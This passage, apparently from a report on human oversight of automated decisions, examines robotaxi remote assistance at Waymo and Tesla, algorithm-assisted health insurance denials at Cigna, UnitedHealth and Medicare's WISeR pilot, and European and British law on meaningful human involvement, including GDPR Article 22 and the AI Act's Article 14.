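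Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. Waymo could have suspended service sooner, but its software also created the queue by sending so many requests for confirmation, and much of the remedy is in the software. Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there need fewer confirmations, and a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals triggers an alert.

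Waymo is therefore responding to a failure of human oversight by reducing that oversight. This may well be right, since a check that adds little safety can do harm when it leaves a car in the middle of a junction. But to judge this, outsiders would need to know how often agents had told a car not to cross, and Waymo has not published that. As another safeguard, Zoox offers fewer robotaxis when its remote staff are too busy, which limits new trips but doesn't help a car that has already stopped.

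Even a larger staff might struggle to clear a jam. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. Agents who help each car separately may not see which one has to move first.

California's DMV adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026. According to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*, companies must be able to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds and must direct their fleets to leave an emergency area within two minutes of an order. The rules also set licensing and training standards for remote staff. The time limits are valuable because officials can measure whether companies meet them, although a test under normal conditions would reveal little about how a company would respond during a blackout.

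Waymo's cars caused gridlock in San Francisco again on July 4. Later that month, Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed federal standards to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency crews and intersections, as Pho (2026) reported in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*. The city's mayor, who had welcomed Waymo's expansion, supported the proposal.

### A wrong answer in Austin

Remote staff can also answer promptly but incorrectly. On the morning of January 12, 2026, a school bus in Austin stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped, as Texas law requires. It then sent a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus.

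This account comes from the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and the Waymo had been the first to stop for it. Without the remote agent's intervention, it might have obeyed the law better than the drivers around it. The agent turned a right decision into a wrong one, which is the risk that the break-even formula for medical reviewers accounts for.

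All seven companies had assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but he argues in his report that this case casts doubt on that assurance. The protection probably works better when the software can recognize the danger for itself. If an agent suggests a path and a cyclist rides into it, the car's sensors can detect the cyclist and the software can keep the car from moving. In Austin, the software requested help because it could not confidently identify what the sensors had detected, so it had little basis for overruling the agent's answer. Waymo could reduce this risk by requiring a second opinion before a car passes a possible school bus, though this would give its agents more work.

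In his report, Markey also asks whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. But the agent was in Michigan, so the case is poor evidence for his concern about overseas staff.

Remote staff can't be blamed for all of Waymo's trouble with school buses. Austin's school district counted 19 violations and Atlanta's schools reported six, but investigators have published details of a remote agent's role in only one. Waymo recalled 3,067 cars in December 2025 to correct their software. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of whether the correction had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo said the update was complete (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations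 since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

### Crashes with a remote driver

Tesla's remote drivers have also had crashes. In Houston, a remote operator drove a taxi that had stopped on a dead-end street onto a grassy slope and into a tree stump at 2 miles an hour. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that this was the first crash for which Tesla told NHTSA that the driver was remote. Two earlier incidents, in July 2025 and January 2026, also involved remote intervention.

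Tesla's speed limit worked as intended in Houston, since hitting a stump at walking pace is unlikely to hurt anyone. Tesla's reply to Markey is more troubling. He had asked each company to describe any crash or near miss in which remote staff played a part. Tesla replied in March 2026, after both earlier incidents, but did not answer that question. It withheld several answers, saying they would reveal trade secrets.

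### Whether safety depends on the staff

The companies reply that their vehicles never depend on remote staff for immediate safety. Waymo says its software handles all braking and evasive action, and that requests for help are not meant to prevent collisions. Aurora says its trucks will make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway, if nobody answers their requests for help.

In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo travelling at 17 miles an hour braked but still hit a student, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote agent called the emergency services and directed the car to the kerb only after the crash. No agent could have reacted in time to prevent the collision, and Waymo doesn't claim that one could have.

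Waymo also cites its safety record. It reports 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse over its first 127 million driverless miles than human drivers had in the same areas. Researchers at Hunter College in New York dispute this record. According to Walford, they found that Waymo's rate of serious-injury and fatal crashes is 1.5 times higher than that of the city's taxi and other for-hire drivers. Waymo's comparison has the advantage of using the same areas, though the company has an obvious interest in the result. The Hunter researchers compared its cars across the country with professional drivers in one city, where traffic may be slower.

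As with Tesla's supervised cars, both comparisons measure the software and the people together, so neither isolates the contribution of remote staff. Crash rates also leave out much of the harm that remote assistance can cause or prevent, such as a taxi delaying a fire engine.

In their reply, the companies are probably right about last-second braking, but they define safety narrowly. The Waymo in Austin might have braked in time if a child had run out from behind the school bus. The law requires drivers to stop for school buses so that children's safety doesn't depend on last-second braking.

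## The doctor who signs: AI in health insurance denials

American health insurers say that software advises and a clinician makes every decision to refuse payment on medical grounds, the reverse of Waymo's system, in which remote staff advise and the software decides. Many states require one of the insurer's doctors to review such refusals, so both regulators and patients rely on this claim. A patient who receives a denial letter can see which doctor signed it, but not what the doctor did before signing.

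### Where the software comes in

Insurers control spending at several points. In prior authorisation, a doctor must ask the insurer to approve a treatment before providing it. In claim review, the insurer decides whether to pay for a treatment the patient has already had. Insurers also review ongoing long stays in nursing homes and decide when to stop paying.

In a conventional claim review, a nurse screens the claim, then a medical director (a doctor employed by the insurer) decides. Software can approve requests that plainly meet the rules, flag claims with mismatched billing codes, predict how much care a patient will need, or read the file and recommend a decision. The clinician may not work for the insurer. According to the USC Schaeffer Center, many insurers hire technology firms to make prior authorisation decisions for their Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the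 federal Medicare programme for older people.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a Cigna system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Cigna listed the tests and treatments it would accept for each illness. Software compared each claim with the list and marked mismatches for denial, and medical directors then signed the denials in batches. "We literally click and submit", one former Cigna doctor said. In two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

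At that speed, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks for one doctor. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full-time for the whole two months. Some of the reviews could have been careful, but not many. If the doctors had spent all 100 hours on five-minute reviews, they would have completed 1,200, or 0.4% of the total.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It declined to explain further. It also said that PxDx applied only after treatment, so nobody went without care because of it. That is true of the treatment already given, but a patient left with the bill may hesitate before having the next test.

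The doctors could not have read the patients' files in 1.2 seconds, but the denials may still have been right. PxDx was a list of matching codes and required no AI in the modern sense. If the list was medically sound and the codes were correct, a doctor who studied each file might have reached the same answer nearly every time. Medicare also automatically rejects wrongly coded claims.

But Cigna told patients, in letters signed by a doctor, that their care was "not medically necessary", whereas Medicare's automatic system does not reject claims on medical grounds. A letter saying that the diagnosis code was missing from Cigna's list would have been more honest, and more useful to a patient whose doctor had entered the wrong code. Maryland's insurance regulator said that medical directors would find it difficult to comply with state law if they were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output,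 although Cigna's lawyers had approved the idea.

The savings seem to have depended on doctors not reviewing each claim. In 2014, Cigna estimated that adding a nerve test to the list would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim. It then added the test. Former executives said that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so conventional reviews would have cost Cigna more than they saved.

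Slower review does not guarantee a better decision. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. Van Terheyden is a physician, so he was better equipped to persist than most patients.

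### UnitedHealth's predicted stays

UnitedHealth's nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for instance in a nursing home. Patients and their families sued in federal court in Minnesota in 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used these predictions to refuse care under Medicare Advantage plans. They say managers pressured staff to keep patients' stays close to the predicted length. UnitedHealth has said that the tool does not make coverage decisions and only helps staff anticipate what care a patient may need.

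Both accounts could be partly true. A staff member might read a file for half an hour, conclude that the patient needs another week, and still end the coverage because her manager tracks how far she departs from the prediction. She would know enough to oversee the tool but have little power to depart from it. Timing reviews exposed so much at Cigna, but it would reveal nothing wrong with hers. The relevant evidence would be her targets, how often she and her colleagues departed from the prediction, and what happened to them when they did.

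Holding staff to the prediction would harm patients even if the tool were accurate on average. Suppose it predicts 17 days for a certain kind of patient, and half of such patients recover by then. The other half need longer, and only someone who examines a patient can tell which half she is in.

The court has not yet decided whose account is right. According to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025), Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth broke the terms of its own insurance documents. The case may depend on what UnitedHealth promised in those documents about who would make coverage decisions.

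In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records on whether it had designed the algorithm to override doctors' judgment, Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* reports. In August, the two sides were still arguing over which defences UnitedHealth could raise. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) objects that the company tried to add a defence more than a year after the deadline.

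### Why successful appeals are weak evidence

Very few patients appeal, so the share of appeals that succeed is not a reliable measure of the share of denials that are wrong, though critics of insurers often treat it as one. As Rogin reported for PBS News Hour, insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021, and customers appealed about 0.2% of them, or roughly 98,000. If nine in ten of those appeals had succeeded, that would establish about 88,000 wrong denials, less than 0.2% of the total. The true error rate could be almost anything above that, because almost 49 million denials would remain untested.

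People who appeal are also more likely than those who don't to have a strong case, a large bill or a doctor willing to write letters, so their denials are probably wrong more often than other denials. Some appeals succeed because the doctor sends a document that was missing the first time, in which case the reviewer may have judged the original file correctly.

The lack of appeals is also weak evidence that an insurer's denials are correct. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, and former employees said the company knew many would rather pay a few hundred dollars than go through the process. A random sample would be far more informative. If independent doctors reviewed the full files of 400 randomly chosen denials, they could estimate the error rate to within about five percentage points, however many denials the insurer had issued.

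### Rules that require a clinician

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a physician or another qualified health professional to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Software may assist, but it must consider the patient's history and circumstances and not rely only on group data. Medicare similarly tightened its rules for private plans in 2024, requiring them to base decisions on the individual patient and to have a physician or other suitable professional review a denial before it goes out.

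The requirement to consider the individual would rule out the practice alleged against UnitedHealth. The requirement for a clinician would do less to prevent denials like Cigna's, which already carried a doctor's signature. Neither SB 1120 nor the Medicare rules set a minimum time for a review. An older California regulation requires a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of each claim, and the state's former insurance commissioner, Dave Jones, found it hard to imagine that a review lasting a few seconds would satisfy it. That standard may be more effective against a system like PxDx than a rule about who decides.

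Other reforms mainly aim to reduce delays. According to Undark (2026), most public-sector plans have had to meet deadlines for prior authorisation since January 2026, and private insurers have pledged to require it for fewer services. Deadlines help patients waiting for an answer, but they don't give clinicians more time to review each case.

*Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* (Raza, Gerke and colleagues, 2026) calls for more transparency about how AI tools approve or deny claims. Without it, regulators can check little more than whether a clinician signed a denial.

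### Medicare makes the same promise

In January 2026, the federal government began using AI-assisted prior authorisation in traditional Medicare, where doctors had rarely needed advance approval. The six-year pilot, called WISeR, covers six states and more than a dozen kinds of procedure that Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds. In each state, a private technology company handles the requests. Doctors can skip the request, but the claim then goes through review before Medicare pays.

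*WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, published by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, gives several versions of the assurance about human review. In one, a clinician with relevant expertise "must review every non-affirmation" (refusal). In another, refusals "cannot be performed solely by technology". In a third, the recommendation comes from a licensed clinician, "not a machine". A clinician who approved the software's refusals in batches would arguably satisfy the second version but not the third. Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics* reports that when reporters asked about the algorithm used in Oklahoma, CMS and the contractor, Humata Health, declined to explain its logic, and CMS replied that licensed clinicians would finalise any denials.

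The contractors have a financial reason to refuse requests, because CMS pays them a percentage of the savings from their reviews. To discourage wrongful refusals, CMS audits decisions, makes contractors bear the cost of unlimited resubmissions, takes back the payment if an appeal succeeds, and can expel a contractor that is often wrong. It also pays contractors less if their quality scores are low, but EFF, a digital-rights group that sued for the programme's records, found that low scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%.

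Suppose two contractors each handle 1,000 requests of equal value, and one refuses 200 while the other refuses 300. If pay is proportional to refusals, the second earns 50% more, and after a 10% penalty it still earns 35% more. Audits and appeals would have to provide the rest of the deterrent. But patients and doctors can appeal only a denied claim, so a patient who gives up on the treatment after a refusal has nothing to appeal. CMS calculates the contractors' pay from "requests that did not result in a paid claim", according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, quoted in Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

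The start was chaotic. Innovaccer, the contractor for Ohio, warned CMS a month before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. EFF's records also show that one request went unanswered for 83 days. In February, CMS told the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, and learned that the Arizona contractor had sent no letters. The Arizona company replied that its problems "did not affect the clinical review process", but even a sound review is of little use to patients who aren't told the result.

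In Washington State, CMS complained to Virtix Health about blank or incomplete decision letters and "denial patterns that raise questions". Virtix had refused more requests than it approved in the first three months. In an April survey, hospitals in the state said approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks.

A high refusal rate might be appropriate for procedures chosen because doctors overuse them. The figures for Texas are more informative about the human reviewers. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that the contractor there approved 62% of requests at first and 84% after a physician's review. So physicians reversed 58% of the initial refusals (22 of every 38).

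If this was the review that CMS requires before every refusal, the physicians were not rubber-stamping, although the first stage was a poor guide to what Medicare should cover. If the figure reflects requests that doctors chose to resubmit, it has the same bias as appeals. Either way, it comes from one state in the first months. CMS could settle the matter by publishing, for each contractor, how long clinicians spend on a refusal and how often they overrule the software. The experiments on automation bias suggest that some clinicians would rarely overrule it.

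In May 2026, GAO concluded that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies, and that CMS should have submitted it to Congress first. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal the programme. WISeR continues under a stopgap spending law that expires on December 11, and Hanson notes that the next spending bill could stop it. CMS may expand WISeR. A planning document that EFF obtained lists cancer treatment and air ambulances among possible additions, and a slow or careless review of those could do much more harm.

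The pilot has already changed how patients are treated. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) describes a study that compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country. In the first six months, patients there received steroid injections 15% less often than trends elsewhere would predict, and the other targeted services nearly 20% less often. The gap narrowed after the first three months. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, points out that use of services planned for WISeR but never added did not change significantly, so the approval requirement probably caused the drop.

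The researchers can't yet say whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary. The study also doesn't separate the effect of AI from that of prior authorisation, which can reduce treatment without any software. Some of the decline may come from doctors who no longer make requests because they know they would fail or want to avoid the paperwork. CMS promises that a clinician will review every refusal, but that review doesn't cover treatments that doctors never request.

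## Laws that depend on whether a human took part in the decision

American insurance laws require a clinician to make or review certain refusals. In European data protection law, human involvement can determine whether a rule applies, so organisations have a legal as well as a commercial reason to claim human control.

### Decisions made "solely" by software

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract makes that necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

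The word "solely" narrows the article considerably. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, relays two criticisms from other scholars. One is that significant decisions with no human involvement may be rare, so the article covers little. For example, it doesn't apply if software recommends which students a university should admit but an employee makes the final decision. The other, which Green shares, is that organisations can evade the article by having someone rubber-stamp the outputs.

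European data protection authorities state in their guidelines, quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), that an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". Oversight must be more than a "token gesture", and the person responsible for it needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidelines don't specify how often that person should be expected to change decisions.

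### A score that counted as the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different approach in a December 2023 ruling about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked the agency what data it held and how it had reached the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

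The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, the credit agency would owe applicants no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

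Under this ruling, a score can count as the decision even when a bank's staff have full authority to ignore it, if they hardly ever do. The judges did not say how heavily staff must rely on the score. The case also involved two separate companies, so it is less clear how the ruling applies to a bank that produces its own scores, though such a bank would at least have the information the applicant wants.

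### The British test

The United Kingdom has since rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025), a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act also relaxed the restrictions on these decisions, so organisations may now generally make them if they provide certain safeguards. Tighter limits apply where sensitive data such as health records are involved. According to *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026), the safeguards have applied since 5 February 2026 and include the rights to receive information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

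Human review therefore has two legal functions, as LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026) explains. Review before a decision can keep it out of the "solely automated" category, and review afterwards can be one of the safeguards for decisions within that category. The law firm DAC Beachcroft points out that anyone judging whether review before a decision was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone, as a credit score does.

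The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has looked at how employers use automated recruitment tools. Its *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of these employers thought their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers reviewed the scores and chose who went forward. But the evidence suggested that many decisions were in practice solely automated. Managers with many applications concentrated on the high scorers and were unlikely to look at the rest.

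The regulator gives the example of a tool that marks candidates red, amber or green. A manager was trained to review all the scores, but she studies the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. In the regulator's view, she has rubber-stamped the red rejections, so those decisions are solely automated. A successful candidate may therefore have had meaningful human attention while a rejected candidate in the same round had none.

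This is a sensible way to apply the test, because the people a tool rejects are most likely to need protection from its mistakes. Employers also can't claim human involvement on the grounds that people chose what the tool measures and how much weight each factor gets. The ICO doesn't count those choices as involvement in a decision, since they are made long before any candidate applies. Employers must either give every candidate meaningful human attention or accept that some decisions are automated and provide the safeguards. In a survey the ICO cites, 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel professionals said they automated rejections entirely, so the second option would be more honest for many employers.

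### A loan officer who nearly always agrees

Suppose a bank's software marks 50 of 100 loan applications green, 20 amber and 30 red. A loan officer with authority to overrule the software does so in three amber cases and follows it in the other 97. She may have studied every file and agreed with all the red marks on their merits, or she may have studied the amber files and then refused the red ones after a glance. The table shows how each rule would probably treat her decisions.

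| Rule | She studied every file | She only glanced at the red files |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22, read literally | Not solely automated | Not solely automated |
| European guidelines on Article 22 | Not solely automated | The 30 red refusals are solely automated |
| SCHUFA ruling, if an outside agency supplies the marks | Arguable, since a red mark always led to refusal | The agency's mark is an automated decision |
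| British test | Probably not solely automated, though the bank's reliance on profiling counts against it | The 30 red refusals are solely automated |

The bank's record of 97 agreements is the same in both cases. If the software is good, a careful officer might disagree with it only three times in 100, so frequent agreement doesn't prove that she is careless. The three overrides don't prove that she is careful either, since she might make them for the applicants who complained loudest. To tell the difference, a regulator would need to know whether she opened each red file, how long she spent on it, and whether her notes mention anything the software had not considered. The bank could also plant a few wrongly marked files and see whether she noticed.

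The SCHUFA ruling is easier to enforce because an applicant can point to a pattern of refusals without reconstructing what an officer was thinking. However, officers have good reason to rely heavily on an accurate score, so it may be hard to distinguish an officer who examined each file and independently agreed with the score from one who deferred to it. Mistaking the first for the second seems tolerable if the consequence is that the applicant gets an explanation and a chance to object.

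### What an applicant loses when the review is real

Huq points out that the new British safeguards do not extend to decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influenced the outcome. An applicant therefore has a right to contest a refusal under these provisions if the officer only glanced at the file, but not if she studied it.

That would be reasonable if careful reviewers were reliable, but the physicians in the heart-sound experiment listened to each recording and still gave wrong answers when they followed a failing AI. Likewise, an officer who has seen the software's red mark can read the file, find reasons to agree with the mark and sincerely believe that she decided for herself. Other protections may help the applicant. LOTI and Shoosmiths note that wider data protection law and public-sector rules often require review and transparency for decisions outside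 Article 22.

Huq proposes a fallback for decisions by public authorities, based on a 1970s case about schools in Tameside. A newly elected council had decided to keep its selective grammar schools, and teachers threatened not to help select the pupils. The education secretary ordered the council to carry out an earlier plan to make the schools comprehensive. Lord Diplock held that the secretary had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the council could select pupils without the teachers. Officials have since had a duty to inquire before they decide. Huq argues that an official who relies substantially on an AI recommendation should also inquire whether the system is suitable and reliable.

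The duty would be valuable because it covers the system as well as the individual file. An official who reads every file carefully may still never learn that the software performs badly for a certain group. But courts let authorities largely choose their own inquiries, and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with them. Paul Craig, a scholar of administrative law, has questioned whether that standard is strict enough for AI. Huq thinks it is, because heavy reliance on a system can make information about its reliability essential to a rational decision. Someone who doesn't know that AI was involved is also unlikely to go to court over it. And the duty binds public authorities, so it would not help our loan applicant against a private bank.

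### Other exemptions for human involvement

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and lending, but exempts some that do not materially influence a decision. Software that polishes work a person has already completed can qualify for the exemption. So can software that looks for odd patterns in past decisions, if it is not meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review. The developer decides whether its system qualifies and must document its reasons. National authorities should be able to request those reasons, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. The exemption is unavailable to systems that profile people, so credit scoring could not qualify.

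The Act's labelling rules contain a more generous exemption. Under Article 50, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it, unless the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. The disclosure duty has applied since 2 August 2026. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the European Commission has published guidelines on Article 50 and a voluntary code on marking AI content.

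A newspaper can therefore publish an AI-written article about an election without a label if an editor has reviewed it. The condition about responsibility protects readers, because they know whom to blame for a false statement. But the Act does not specify how thorough the review must be, and readers who don't know that AI wrote the article won't know to ask whether the editor checked the facts. They are in the same position as the German bank customers who read that their advice came from a banker and never learned about the neural network.

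American legislators use a wider range of conditions. SSRC's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, an overview of US legislation, describes bills that prohibit businesses from "solely relying" on AI, bills that require a human to be the "final" decision-maker, and bills that only require businesses to keep in-person assistance available. Others demand "oversight", "significant oversight", "review", "meaningful review" or "affirmative review". The loan officer who glances at red files would satisfy a literal ban on sole reliance, and she is the final decision-maker. A bank could meet a duty to preserve in-person assistance with a help desk that has no influence on loans. Her refusals would be in doubt only under the bills that require review of some quality, and only if a regulator or court decided what words like "meaningful" mean.

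### Article 14 of the AI Act, clause by clause

Article 14 of the AI Act avoids some of these problems because it applies whether software makes a decision or only recommends one, so a bank could not escape it by adding a loan officer. The article's first paragraph requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The aim of this oversight, under the second paragraph, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse.

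The third paragraph requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it. The developer must build these measures into the system where that is technically feasible, specify measures for the organisation using the system to carry out, or do both. The fourth paragraph then lists what the developer must enable an overseer to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

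- Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions. The loan officer would need to know, for instance, if its scores were unreliable for recent immigrants with short credit histories.
- Remain aware of automation bias. The Act mentions this particularly for systems that make recommendations to human decision-makers.
- Interpret the output correctly. A red mark might mean a one in ten chance of default or a one in three chance, and she should know which.
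- Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

A safe halt is harder to picture for a lender than for an industrial machine. It might mean that the lender sends no automatic refusals until someone has checked the software, which is practical only if the lender has another way to process applications.

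The fifth paragraph concerns systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate, although mistaken police matches can lead to wrongful arrests. If each verifier misses 30% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 9%. But the second check adds much less if the same blurred photograph and high confidence score mislead them both.

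Article 14 deals fairly well with the knowledge and power that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight, but does much less about motives. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But a loan officer could have all of these and still approve whatever the software recommends because her bonus depends on how many files she closes.

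Laux analysed the draft Act and complained that it required effective oversight but gave little guidance on how to achieve it. He acknowledged that a law covering so many industries might not be able to do more before anyone had written technical standards. The draft also raised the question of whether overriding a system is always desirable. Some aircraft makers let the automation overrule the pilot to prevent human error, which is hard to reconcile with a human's right to override. The European Parliament proposed that people should not interfere where this would increase risks or harm performance. The final text leaves this out, so an overseer must have the power to override a system even if, like the dermatology physicians in an earlier section, she would make its results worse.

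### When Article 14 applies

Article 14 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The July amendments postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems the Act classifies as high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU's legislators blamed delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

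Many systems will be exempt for longer. If a type and model of system is already on the market before the relevant date, companies may keep selling it without meeting the new requirements until its design changes significantly. A bank could therefore buy a credit-scoring system in 2028 that does not have to comply with Article 14, provided the first unit went on sale in time. The European Commission can also limit the oversight requirements for AI in certain products if other EU laws give equal protection. Until these dates, a developer that calls its lending software "designed for human oversight under the AI Act" is citing a requirement it does not yet have to meet.

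### Can a law make people aware of their own bias?

The clause on automation bias is unusual because it turns a finding from psychology into a legal duty. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier examine how to enforce it. They argue that the Act focuses on developers and so does not adequately address causes of the bias in a system's design and in the setting where people use it. They also question whether the law should regulate the risk of bias itself instead of only requiring awareness of it.

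Their doubts are well founded. A requirement that developers put a warning on the loan officer's screen would be easy to enforce, because an inspector can confirm that the warning is there. But it would probably accomplish little, since even training does not remove the bias. An officer who is fully aware of the bias may still have 200 files to get through by Friday. The bank, not the developer, controls her workload, and it can point out that the developer's warning was on her screen.

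Proving the bias in a single case would be even harder. A refused applicant would have to show that the officer agreed with the software because it was software, and that the officer would otherwise have decided differently.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that technical standards should refer to the state of research on automation bias. This could make the duty more concrete, because a developer that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the Act. For example, a standard could require developers to test, before selling a system, how often typical users catch its wrong outputs. In 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to specify procedures for human oversight, but the delay in producing standards is one reason the whole article has been postponed.

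The July amendments also weakened a more general duty to educate staff. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy" in any individual. Small companies had found the old duty burdensome, and no course can guarantee what a person learns. But a bank can now comply with this duty even if its loan officers trust AI output as uncritically after a course as they did before.

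In the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody says how companies should comply with the oversight rules or how anyone will enforce them. That overstates the problem, since the Act provides for fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. But regulators lack a measure of whether an overseer is good enough for a company to avoid a fine.

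### Officials who doubt the human in the loop

Some of the officials responsible for these rules share the critics' doubts. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published a list of false assumptions about human oversight in September 2025. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) rejects, among others, the assumptions that:

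- systems will only meet the conditions their designers expected;
- a system will hand over to a person when it meets an unusual case;
- automation does not affect human judgment;
- a decision is not automated if a person supervises it;
- the supervisor has the authority to decide;
- a human and a machine together work better than either alone.

EDPS illustrates the fourth with a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to classify suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers decided what to do with each suspect but often followed the tool. EDPS cites a scholar's term for such arrangements, "quasi-automation". It recommends that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume the decision is automated and design the oversight as if the system were acting alone. EDPS says this is not a legal interpretation, but the recommendation is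 close to the reasoning in SCHUFA and would extend that reasoning to a bank that produces its own scores.

England's exam grading in 2020 shows why it matters what authority the humans involved have. The exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how it applied the algorithm. Ofqual could have truthfully said that experts were advising on the grades, but students could not have learned from this whether anyone could correct them.

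EDPS attributes two Boeing 737 MAX crashes partly to overreliance on automation, but it also reports that the pilots distrusted the system and struggled to override it. They seem to have lacked knowledge and usable controls rather than scepticism. Officers' frequent agreement with the Durham tool does not establish bias unless they also followed it when it was wrong. These examples show how oversight can fail, but not how often.

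In the UK, a joint committee of both houses of Parliament reached a similar view in September 2026. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes its conclusion that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for meaningful involvement. The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

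This kind of independence would be hard to achieve, because a loan officer who sees a red mark before she opens the file cannot easily forget it. Asking her to decide first might help, although it did not help the physicians in the heart-sound experiment. But if Parliament wrote the committee's condition into the British test, a strict reading would have the welcome side effect of giving more people the right to contest decisions, because more decisions would count as solely automated.

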